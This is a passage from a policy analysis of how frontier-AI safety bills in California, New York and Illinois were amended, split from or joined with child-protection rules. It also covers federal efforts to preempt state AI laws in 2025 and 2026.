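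Legislators also removed contractors from whistleblower protection, which narrowed another addition that helps to enforce the core. The July text covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and it stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that did such work. The committee noted that the new text would leave auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it) without protection. The audit was dropped in the same two weeks, so the state lost two ways of hearing from outsiders. In their July letter, the trade groups had asked to keep contractors out of the definition of "employee" because they feared disputes over who counts as one. But they had also suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors. Legislators used "covered employee" and left contractors out, which went further than the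 trade groups had asked.

The override of local rules is the only one of these changes that added a provision. According to Plural Policy, it applies to rules "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city can still regulate AI for other purposes. It leaves every state duty intact. Developers gained protection from differing local rules, and the state probably gave up little, because few cities have the staff to supervise the training of a frontier model.

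Narrowing the definitions may have weakened the bill's core provisions more than any of these changes did. The July 2025 wording would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage to property, including intangible property. By September 5, developers had to report theft or loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. The earlier wording might have covered the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which California officials said fell below the reporting threshold.

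The July amendments required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. The September definition of a reportable incident also dropped this duty. The committee's list has no separate entry for the removal, so a negotiator who relied on the list would have missed it.

Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. According to the committee's July analysis, Anthropic had recently mentioned the lower figure when describing its own transparency proposal, so at least one major developer had not needed the increase. But the final text also extended some duties to companies below the revenue threshold, which had none under the July amendments, whatever they trained. It requires every frontier developer to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each new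 model.

The committee's own description of the bill changed from "light-touch" in July to "very light-touch" in September.

### Who supported SB 53, and when

No senator voted against SB 53 in committee or on the floor in the spring. At the July hearing, the bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, the group that had promoted CalCompute in 2024. AI safety groups and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, supported it. So did the University of California and the service workers' union SEIU California. CalCompute may have helped attract the university and the union, because the cluster was to go to the university if possible and three of the consortium's fourteen members would represent labour organisations. Neither gave this reason in the committee's record.

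In July, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. By September 11, after most of the amendments that narrowed the bill, nine groups were listed as holding one of these two positions, up from six. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text. But the trade groups' new letter discusses the September 5 amendments, so they had read it. They thanked Wiener for the improvements and kept their position.

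Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support. Its name is missing from the list of supporters that Senate staff verified on September 9 but appears on the Assembly committee's list two days later. In its letter, Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition could push companies to do less safety work and to publish less about it. It praised the bill's safety frameworks, public reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and penalties, but did not mention CalCompute or the local override. OpenAI, which had asked Newsom in August to accept federal or European commitments in place of state rules, was not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

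The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8. The Senate's votes in May and September give better evidence about additions than anything in the history of SB 1047. No senator opposed the bill in May, when it contained the whistleblower rules and CalCompute but not the safety framework, and eight opposed it in September, when it contained all three. Chamber of Progress also told legislators that it opposed SB 53 "based on its recent amendments", which had added the framework. Some of the eight may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as four months of lobbying, but it is hard to argue that CalCompute made the bill controversial.

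### How New York changes a bill after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, then waited six months for Governor Hochul's decision, because a New York governor can delay requesting a bill until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that governors use this time to negotiate "chapter amendments", and that Hochul has done so more than any of her predecessors.

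New York's governor first tells the sponsors and legislative leaders what she wants changed. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and they introduce a second bill that makes the changes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, and the amending bill appeared in January. It repeals the entire article that the legislature passed in June 2025 and replaces it with a new one, so the original version never took effect. The new version applies from January 2027.

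The legislature is not required to pass the second bill, but its leaders have reason to keep the agreement because they will want the governor's signature on other bills. The sponsor has less leverage than in an ordinary negotiation over amendments, because the legislature has already voted and the only remaining question is what the governor will accept. Legislators who supported a provision in June may have no part in the talks that lead to its removal.

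Hochul began by offering the text of SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The weaker provisions California's legislators had settled on in September became the starting point in New York three months later. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its text. She treated her proposal as a best offer, and the talks stalled for a time.

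| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's offer | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models that cost over $100 million in computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same as SB 53 |
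| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Reports go to | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### What happened to the ban on releasing dangerous models

The largest loss from the bill was its ban on deploying dangerous models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises it as a rule that a large developer could not deploy a frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState describes a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself had found to pose such a risk. On Hunton's reading, the attorney general could have challenged a developer that underestimated its own model's risk.

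The amended law contains no such ban, on either reading. A large developer must assess catastrophic risk and disclose the assessment. It may then release a model it considers unreasonably dangerous, as long as it is honest about the risk and follows its own safety framework. It must withhold such a model only if it has promised to in that framework, which it can later rewrite.

This change weakened the core of the bill, because the ban covered what developers had to do about a serious risk once they had found one. The ban's practical value is harder to judge. Companies seldom announce that a product is unreasonably dangerous, so the attorney general would probably have had to prove it, perhaps only after an accident. Even so, the ban would have given a company's lawyers a stronger reason to object before a risky release than they have now.

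Switching the test from computing cost to revenue also weakened the core of the law. City & State notes that some developers raise billions from investors while earning very little, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue. MultiState thinks both tests reach the most advanced developers, which is true of today's largest companies but may not be true of a well-funded newcomer. The amended law also leaves out "distilled" models, which developers train on a larger model's output to give them similar abilities. Training such a model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a company that copies a dangerous ability this way may escape the law.

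The June bill had hardly any unrelated additions, so none of these changes removed one. It had already lost audits and whistleblower protection, both of which concern catastrophic risk. Bores said New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

The sponsors won some things back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, whereas Hochul had proposed 15 days and only for definite incidents. They must also describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, while California asks how they "approach" them. The difference matters because someone can check a company's description of how it handles a risk. The new office can write further reporting rules, and because developers fund it, enforcement depends less on the state budget. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at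 least partly in New York. Andreessen Horowitz had called SB 1047 unconstitutional because it lacked this kind of limit.

### Dilution or the price of a law?

The strongest argument that these changes diluted the bills comes from the texts. Both states kept the duty to publish a framework but reduced the penalties for ignoring it, and New York dropped its only direct limit on releasing a model. California legislators also don't seem to have needed the changes to win votes. The version with audits and a $10 million penalty passed the privacy committee with no votes against it. The final version passed the Assembly with 59 votes and the Senate with 29, when it needed only 41 and 21. Those members were voting on the weaker text, but the bill had many votes to spare.

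The argument that the changes made enactment possible depends on what the governors were willing to sign. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after it passed both chambers comfortably, so Wiener had good reason to write the next bill with Newsom's approval in mind. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised the bill's "commonsense guardrails" when he signed it. In New York, Hochul had reportedly made her threat explicit.

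This argument is weakest for California's audit, because Newsom's own expert group had recommended independent assessment, and he would have found it awkward to veto a bill for following that advice. The same group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, yet legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The argument is more convincing for New York's release ban, because Newsom had rejected a bill with a similar ban and Hochul's proposal left it out from the start. But Hochul gave way on the 72-hour deadline after presenting her text as a best offer, so the sponsors couldn't know her real limit.

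Once Hochul had agreed to sign, enactment was nearly certain, so by the break-even test for a compromise, New York's deal was worth taking if it kept more of the core's value than the sponsors could expect by refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she had a 30 percent chance of signing the June text anyway, and that after a veto the sponsors had a 40 percent chance of enacting it the following year, when it would be worth 0.8 as much. Refusing would then be worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.8, or about 0.52, so the amended law would have to keep just over half of the core's value. If the veto was certain, it would have to keep only about a third. Someone who thinks most of the bill's value lay in the release ban would still refuse the deal, while someone who thinks it lay in the frameworks and incident reports would accept.

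Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Illinois gives some support to Bores's view. The following year, its legislators adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalty for repeat violations, and added the audit that California and New York had both dropped, but they did not restore the ban on release.

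## One bill or several: child protection in Illinois and other legislatures

A sponsor who wants rules on both catastrophic risk and child safety can put them in one bill or move separate bills at the same time. With one bill, legislators who care mainly about children have to vote for the duties on frontier developers too, and a governor who wants either part has to sign both. Separate bills let legislators and the governor judge each subject on its own, but one may pass while the other fails, and supporters of the failed bill lose their leverage.

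California's legislature put frontier AI and child protection in separate bills in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI bill, and SB 243, which set safety rules for companion chatbots. He vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children and chatbots that he feared would amount to a ban on minors using them. If Wiener had added AB 1064's rules to SB 53 to win votes, Newsom could have blocked them only by vetoing the frontier AI rules too.

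### The joined bills in Illinois

In early 2026, Illinois legislators had both kinds of bill to consider. Representative Daniel Didech filed a joined bill, HB 4705, in January, and Senator Edly-Allen filed the Senate version, SB 3261, on February 3. The same day, she also filed *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), under the title that SB 315 later took. It covered frontier developers without child protection, but it added a consortium to develop a public computing cluster called ILCompute. SB 315 left out both the chatbot rules and the cluster.

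HB 4705 mostly set two systems side by side.

| | Large frontier developer | Large chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, revenue of at least $500 million | Chatbot that minors are likely to use, at least 1 million monthly users, revenue of at least $25 million |
| Published plan | Catastrophic risk | Child safety risk |
| Incidents to report within 15 days | Critical safety incidents | Death or bodily injury of a minor |
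| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |

The attorney general would have enforced both halves. Munis (2026) described SB 3261 as making developers liable if their models harmed a child (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The text of HB 4705 is milder, as it penalises a company for failing to plan, report or tell the truth but creates no new claim for the injury itself.

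The bill's two halves also fitted together badly. The Illinois General Assembly text defines a child safety risk as a risk from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Under a literal reading, a companion-chatbot company that had never trained a frontier model would have had to publish a plan for a risk that its product could not, by definition, pose. A court might have read the definition more broadly, since the $25 million threshold makes little sense otherwise. But drafters can easily make this mistake when they apply the terms of a frontier bill to a different industry.

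### Which companies supported which bill

In April, Anthropic backed SB 3261 and OpenAI backed a rival bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. SB 3444 required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it, and it did not cover child safety. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills, told Munis that its approach was "pretty indefensible".

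OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on either joined bill. The Chicago Sun-Times' *State lawmakers want to rein in artificial intelligence. Here's how* (2026) reported that "a handful of big tech companies" opposed Didech's bill, but did not name them. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it wanted a different frontier bill, but this is poor evidence of what it thought about the chatbot rules, because the main difference was liability for catastrophes.

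By the middle of May both companies supported SB 315. Moore reported that Anthropic also supported the broader HB 4705, so not all developers objected to the addition. This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's 2024 plea for "clean" safety regulation. Anthropic may have thought that child protection belonged in a safety bill but a price rule did not. It also had less to lose than OpenAI, because it doesn't allow users under 18, although some minors presumably use Claude anyway.

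The "red lines" that led Edly-Allen to SB 315 may not have concerned children. The joined bill banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and let the attorney general redefine which companies it covered, while SB 315 does neither. A negotiator who objected to those two provisions had as much reason to prefer SB 315 as one who objected to the chatbot rules.

### Eight bills in the Senate

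SB 315 was part of a package of eight bills that Senate Democrats announced on May 13, with less than three weeks of the session left. Schweikert (2026) described the bills and how they fared in committee in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*.

| Bill | Subject | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Unanimous |
| SB 316 | Companion chatbots, suicide and self-harm | Unanimous |
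| SB 317 | Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot | Unanimous |
| SB 318 | Bots that buy event tickets | Unanimous |
| SB 340 | Sale and use of personal data | On party lines |
| SB 343 | Software that landlords use to coordinate rents | On party lines |
| SB 415 | Facial recognition in schools | Unanimous |
| SB 416 | AI in the classroom | Unanimous |

The two party-line votes are the best argument for a package of separate bills. Republicans could oppose the data and rent bills and still vote for the other six. If there had been a single AI bill, they would have had to weigh frontier safety against rules on landlords.

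SB 315 passed the Senate with 52 votes and the House with 110, far more than the 30 and 60 it needed. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. Didech carried it in the House, although it lacked the child protection in his own bill. With these margins, the core framework clearly didn't need an addition to win more votes. But no chamber voted on the joined bill, which might have passed comfortably too.

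HB 4705 had stalled before the package appeared. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) records that the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27 without a committee vote. Ten more representatives signed on as co-sponsors on May 8, so members were still willing to back it, but it went no further that spring. SB 3261 had no recorded vote either.

SB 316 became the main bill for protecting children from chatbots, and it took a different approach from HB 4705. It required operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users who talk about suicide, direct them to crisis services, remind users at least every three hours that they were talking to a machine, and keep sexually explicit material away from minors. Schweikert's account of the bill mentions no equivalent of the published plans and injury reports in HB 4705. Splitting the subjects therefore changed what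 the child-protection rules would do.

SB 316 also drew objections that nobody made to SB 315. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026) argued that the definition of a companion was broad enough to cover office software that remembers a user's preferences. The trade group also objected that companies would collect more personal data to work out who was a minor, and that local prosecutors and private plaintiffs could all enforce the law, in addition to bringing product liability claims. NetChoice submitted the testimony to a House committee on May 27, the day the House passed SB 315. If one bill had covered both subjects, legislators would have had four days to settle a dispute about product liability before the frontier rules could pass. The split put SB 316's supporters at a disadvantage, because they had to win that argument without attaching their provisions to SB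 315.

Moving bills together can still mix their contents. The May 19 text of SB 315 forbids cities to regulate "disclosures related to the use of artificial intelligence in commercial communications with consumers". The clause is unrelated to catastrophic risk but close to the subject of SB 317, so somebody probably copied it from one bill to the other.

### The audit requirement

SB 315 kept the third-party audit that California and New York had dropped. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks and disclosure. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same day, according to Crowell & Moring, though the law takes effect a year earlier.

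The Illinois General Assembly text of May 19 bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they stay on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

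The audit in SB 315 is more independent and more public than the one in the joined bill, but less useful against a vague framework. The joined bill required only a "reputable" auditor, with no rule on financial interests, and did not require the company to publish anything. But it did require the auditor to report any part of the plan that was too unclear to check, and it let the attorney general read the unredacted report. The May 19 text of SB 315 does not require the auditor to report unclear parts, and it lets the developer redact the attorney general's copy.

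Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told a Senate committee on May 20 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, which helped to shape the bill, complained to the news service Capitol News Illinois that an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass while releasing a risky model. Wisor's description of the audit partly answers Linero's objection, because comparing conduct with a written promise takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe. Auditors would still have to make subjective decisions where the promise is vague.

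In the negotiations, legislators accepted some industry demands that may have been red lines, but they kept the audit requirement, which TechNet, a major trade group, had specifically attacked. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, TechNet could not claim to speak for the companies that the audit would mainly affect.

### Joined bills in Tennessee, Utah and Connecticut

In other states, child protection provisions may have made AI bills more acceptable to the White House as well as to legislators, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation made an exception for child safety.

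Tennessee's version had the same title as HB 4705. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* reported on an April 2026 presentation by Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project. Doris said the White House had reviewed the bill and its sponsors had incorporated the feedback. He also said the bill fit the exceptions because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models.

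The amendments limited the catastrophic-risk duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, tightened the definition of catastrophic risk and replaced full disclosure of internal safety practices with public summaries. They exempted chatbots in video games and customer service but strengthened other protections for minors. It is unclear which of these changes the White House wanted. If it wanted most of them, child protection won the bill some tolerance, and the sponsors gained the rest through concessions on the core catastrophic-risk duties. The Senate then sent the bill from the floor to its Commerce and Labor Committee.

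Combining public safety and child protection in one bill did not win White House support in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for both. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told legislators it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The session ended in March without the bill passing. Utah's bill came two months before the Tennessee presentation, and the administration published its own national policy framework in between, so the different treatment may reflect timing as much as the content of the bills.

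Connecticut did enact a combined law. In *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, Duball and White described SB 5 as a compromise after three years of debate and a veto threat against an earlier bill. It covers frontier models, companion chatbots, automated employment decisions and the testing of new products under relaxed rules. They say the frontier part requires developers to let employees report risks anonymously and to keep company leaders informed. That is much less than the public frameworks, incident reports and audits in Illinois. Connecticut shows that a broad bill can pass, but its frontier requirements are limited. This may be because of the compromise or because the sponsor was always more interested in the other subjects.

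### Separate routes in New York and California

New York also legislated on frontier AI and child protection in 2026, but in separate bills. The Safe By Design Act, which protects children on social media and gaming platforms and turns off their access to AI companions by default, became part of the state budget. Senator Gounardes sponsored both this act and the RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI. Because the legislature has to pass a budget, he had a better way to get child protection enacted than adding it to a frontier AI bill.

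In 2026, California addressed children's safety with companion chatbots in a separate bill, SB 1119. In its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI supported requirements to determine users' ages, assess risks before release, undergo independent audits, give parents controls and limit targeted advertising. It noted that its own product for teenagers already had many of these protections, which made the bill easier to support. Still, OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits and advertising limits in a bill with no frontier provisions that it could gain in exchange. Because the bill was separate, Newsom could decide on it without putting SB 53 at risk.

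### The EU's ban on fake nude images

A European example fits the strict definition of policy creep better than anything in Illinois. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to simplify it and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Weeks later, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The European Parliament and the member states responded by adding a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, and their negotiators reportedly kept it in the deal they reached in May 2026.

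The ban was unrelated to postponing deadlines, but it does not seem to have endangered the package. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, so companies and governments that wanted the delay had to avoid a long dispute. Few respectable companies wanted to defend the apps. An addition is much less likely to endanger a bill when the bill must pass by a deadline and the people the addition burdens have no allies in the legislature. The second condition is much less true of chatbot rules that cover most of the technology industry.

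### Free speech and severability

Child-safety rules can expose a law to First Amendment challenges after it passes, because they often restrict what a service may show or say to minors, or require companies to give opinions about harmful content. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is still unsettled.

Such a challenge can delay the rest of a law, as it did in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online services that children were likely to use to report on how new features might expose them to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice sued, and in September 2023 a federal district judge blocked the whole Act before it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the block on the reporting requirement, which probably violated the First Amendment by making companies judge what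 content might harm children. It also upheld the block on clauses that made no grammatical sense without that requirement. It lifted the block on the other provisions and sent the case back to the district court, holding that it was too early to say whether they could stand alone.

The district judge's order matters as much as the appeal to someone drafting a joined bill. If a court suspended an entire act because of its chatbot rules, the frontier duties would be suspended too, even if nobody had argued that those duties were unconstitutional.

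A court would not necessarily have treated HB 4705 the same way. The bill also required companies to assess risks to minors in their child-safety plans, but those risks concerned what a company's own chatbot did to a child, such as encouraging self-harm, rather than exposure to lawful material in general. Ninth Circuit rulings also do not bind courts in Illinois. The frontier duties could be challenged on similar grounds because they too make companies publish opinions about risk, although catastrophic risk is less closely tied to the content of anyone's speech.

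SB 315 has a severability clause and HB 4705 had none, but the clause only refers to a general Illinois statute that already applies to acts without one. Under that statute, the valid parts of an act survive if they can take effect without the invalid part. Illinois courts also ask whether the legislature would have passed the valid parts alone. If a sponsor adds child protection to win votes, evidence that it won them strengthens the argument that the rest of the act would not have passed without it.

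A sponsor can include the legal risk in the same calculation as the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court has a 40 percent chance of striking down the child-safety rules and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of striking down the core frontier-safety rules with them. Adding the child-safety rules then creates an 8 percent chance that the core is struck down. If a frontier-only bill has a 50 percent chance of enactment, the combined bill needs at least 0.50 ÷ 0.92, or about 54 percent, for the core to be as likely to pass and survive in court. A sponsor who expects a long suspension during the lawsuit should require a higher chance of enactment.

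A governor may act on the same worry before any court does. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026 because the warnings might violate federal free-speech protections. She could do so without affecting the RAISE Act because the warnings were in a separate bill.

A drafter who has to put both subjects in one bill can at least make them easy to separate. HB 4705 gave each kind of company separate penalties and mostly separate duties, but it put both risks into a single "public safety and child protection plan" and banned misleading statements about both in the same sentence. Two plans, each with its own definitions and its own ban on false statements, would have made it easier for a judge to strike down one part of the law and keep the other.

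## Trading other provisions for a limit on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

The AI industry wanted Congress to pass preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. To win votes for it, its backers offered exceptions in 2025 for state laws that protect children and artists, and in 2026 they offered federal bills on those subjects. No such trade had become law by early December 2026.

The 2025 federal proposal did not require developers to address catastrophic risk, and neither did the 2026 package, as far as its contents became known. Broad preemption would therefore have blocked laws like California's SB 53 without replacing them with federal safety rules.

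### Why sponsors look for a must-pass bill

An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats in 2025. A sponsor who can't find 60 votes for a provision can attach it to a must-pass bill, so that senators who block it risk being blamed for stopping the rest of the bill.

Legislators add unrelated provisions to the annual defence bill for this reason. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a water-projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

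A budget reconciliation bill is even more attractive, because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Both parties therefore put as many of their priorities into it as they can, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Byrd Rule limits this by excluding provisions that have too little to do with the budget, so a sponsor who wants to change policy through reconciliation has to tie the change to the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, assesses each provision under the rule.

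### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the reconciliation bill containing President Trump's tax and spending plans. After consulting consumer groups, they exempted state laws with criminal penalties, IAPP reported. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but the Rules Committee stopped her before the bill reached the floor. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Members were deciding mainly on taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of how many of them supported the moratorium.

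A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed the Senate's Byrd Rule, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of federal money. The bill added $500 million to a $42.5 billion programme for broadband in poorly served areas. A state that took any of the new money but kept enforcing its AI laws could lose its share of the whole programme. The parliamentarian accepted this, which surprised several people who had worked in or lobbied the Senate. Five days later she reopened the question, and the sponsors then made clear that a state could refuse the new money and keep the rest.

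This met the procedural rule, but the pressure fell mostly on rural, Republican-led states, which were already less inclined to regulate AI and whose senators Cruz needed. Obsolete points out that Montana and New York were due similar sums from the programme, but the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. New York could afford to refuse its share of the $500 million and go on regulating.

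The moratorium also went further than many companies had asked. In submissions to the White House earlier that year, OpenAI and Google had asked for a national framework to replace state rules, although OpenAI's would have been voluntary. The trade group TechNet had suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic had not asked for preemption, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but he championed the moratorium in the House.

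### The deal with Senator Blackburn

By late June, opponents were preparing an amendment to remove the moratorium. Axios reported that they would need four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Four had openly opposed the moratorium since the Senate debate began, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI copies of artists' voices. If only Blackburn changed sides, the vote would be tied 50–50 and the amendment would fail. That made her support very valuable to Cruz, although it might not have been enough, because other Republicans also had doubts.

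On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a revised version that shortened the proposed moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. The revised version kept the link to broadband money.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours later. She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amendment passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it.

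That margin probably exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. A few days earlier, its opponents were still trying to secure four Republican votes. Once the deal collapsed, hardly any senators had a reason to go on record for a provision that was about to lose. Keeping the moratorium would also have endangered the whole bill in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in May, promised to oppose it if it returned with the moratorium. The House had passed the bill 215–214, so one switched vote would have defeated it.

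### Why the exception did not hold her vote

The exception protected less than its list of subjects suggested, and could have failed to protect the laws that dealt most directly with children and AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes the text, which covered a "generally applicable" law that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". New York legislators, for example, were considering a bill to make chatbot companies give suicide-hotline details to users who mention self-harm. Such a law applies only to AI products, so a company could argue that it is not generally applicable, or that the burden is disproportionate because other products have no such duty.

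Cantwell was campaigning against the deal, so she had reason to read it in the worst light, and her further claim that it would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies is much harder to assess. But the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also doubted that the exception would protect the laws it was meant to cover, according to Obsolete. Axios reported that Blackburn herself called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

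Better wording might not have kept Blackburn's vote either. In May, she had said that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed "something that is federally preemptive", meaning a federal law to replace the state ones. When she withdrew, she named the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law as examples. Cruz had offered to exempt some state laws, but she wanted Congress to pass federal legislation before it blocked any of them.

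The deal was also a private bargain that left out the bill's other supporters. The parents' groups and artists whom Blackburn wanted to protect could object to the burden test only after she had agreed to it. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse.

The attempt left state legislators more determined. A bipartisan group of legislators who work on AI said the provision had "further united us". In November, Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, told Pluribus News that "we really have a mandate now" to regulate AI.

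### The defence bill of December 2025

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), an analyst at the Center for American Progress. Trump backed the effort the next day, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", Fox News reported.

Industry groups supported the renewed effort. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce favoured a moratorium, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Most of that saving would have to come from indirect effects such as faster economic growth, because state AI laws cost the federal government little directly.

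State officials from both parties objected. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator who had led Connecticut's work on AI, told Whitford that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (*Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, 2025). John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called the proposal "controversial". On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had pushed for the proposal, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

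The people who negotiate the final text of a must-pass bill can drop one provision and still pass the rest, so opponents only have to make keeping it more trouble than it is worth. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defence bill also needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* also blames the proposal's content, because supporters had twice pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard.

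Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in the broadband programme that Cruz had used. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so companies still had to comply with existing state laws unless a court blocked them.

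### The White House framework and the "four Cs"

Some of the president's allies wanted any preemption bill to address four subjects that became known as the "four Cs": children, creators, communities and censorship. "Communities" included people worried about paying for data centres through their electricity bills. "Censorship" meant the suspected bias of AI models against conservative opinions.

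On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework with seven priorities, listed in Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The first four match the four Cs. The table compares them with the package that Blackburn and the White House were negotiating by June.

| White House priority, March 2026 | Which of the four Cs | What the June package offered |
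|---|---|---|
| Protecting children and empowering parents | Children | Kids Online Safety Act and age checks |
| Safeguarding and strengthening communities | Communities | Blackburn's office said the package covered them, but named no separate bill |
| Respecting intellectual property and supporting creators | Creators | NO FAKES Act |
| Preventing censorship and protecting free speech | Censorship | Nothing reported |
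| Enabling innovation and American dominance in AI | – | Nothing reported beyond preemption |
| Educating Americans and training workers | – | Nothing reported |
| Setting a federal framework and overriding "cumbersome" state laws | – | Preemption of disputed breadth |

The administration wanted Congress to pass a law based on the framework by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). The framework would let states enforce generally applicable laws on matters such as child protection and fraud, decide how their own agencies use AI, and control where companies build data centres. But its protection for child-safety laws had the same weakness as the 2025 exception, because a law written only for chatbots may not count as generally applicable.

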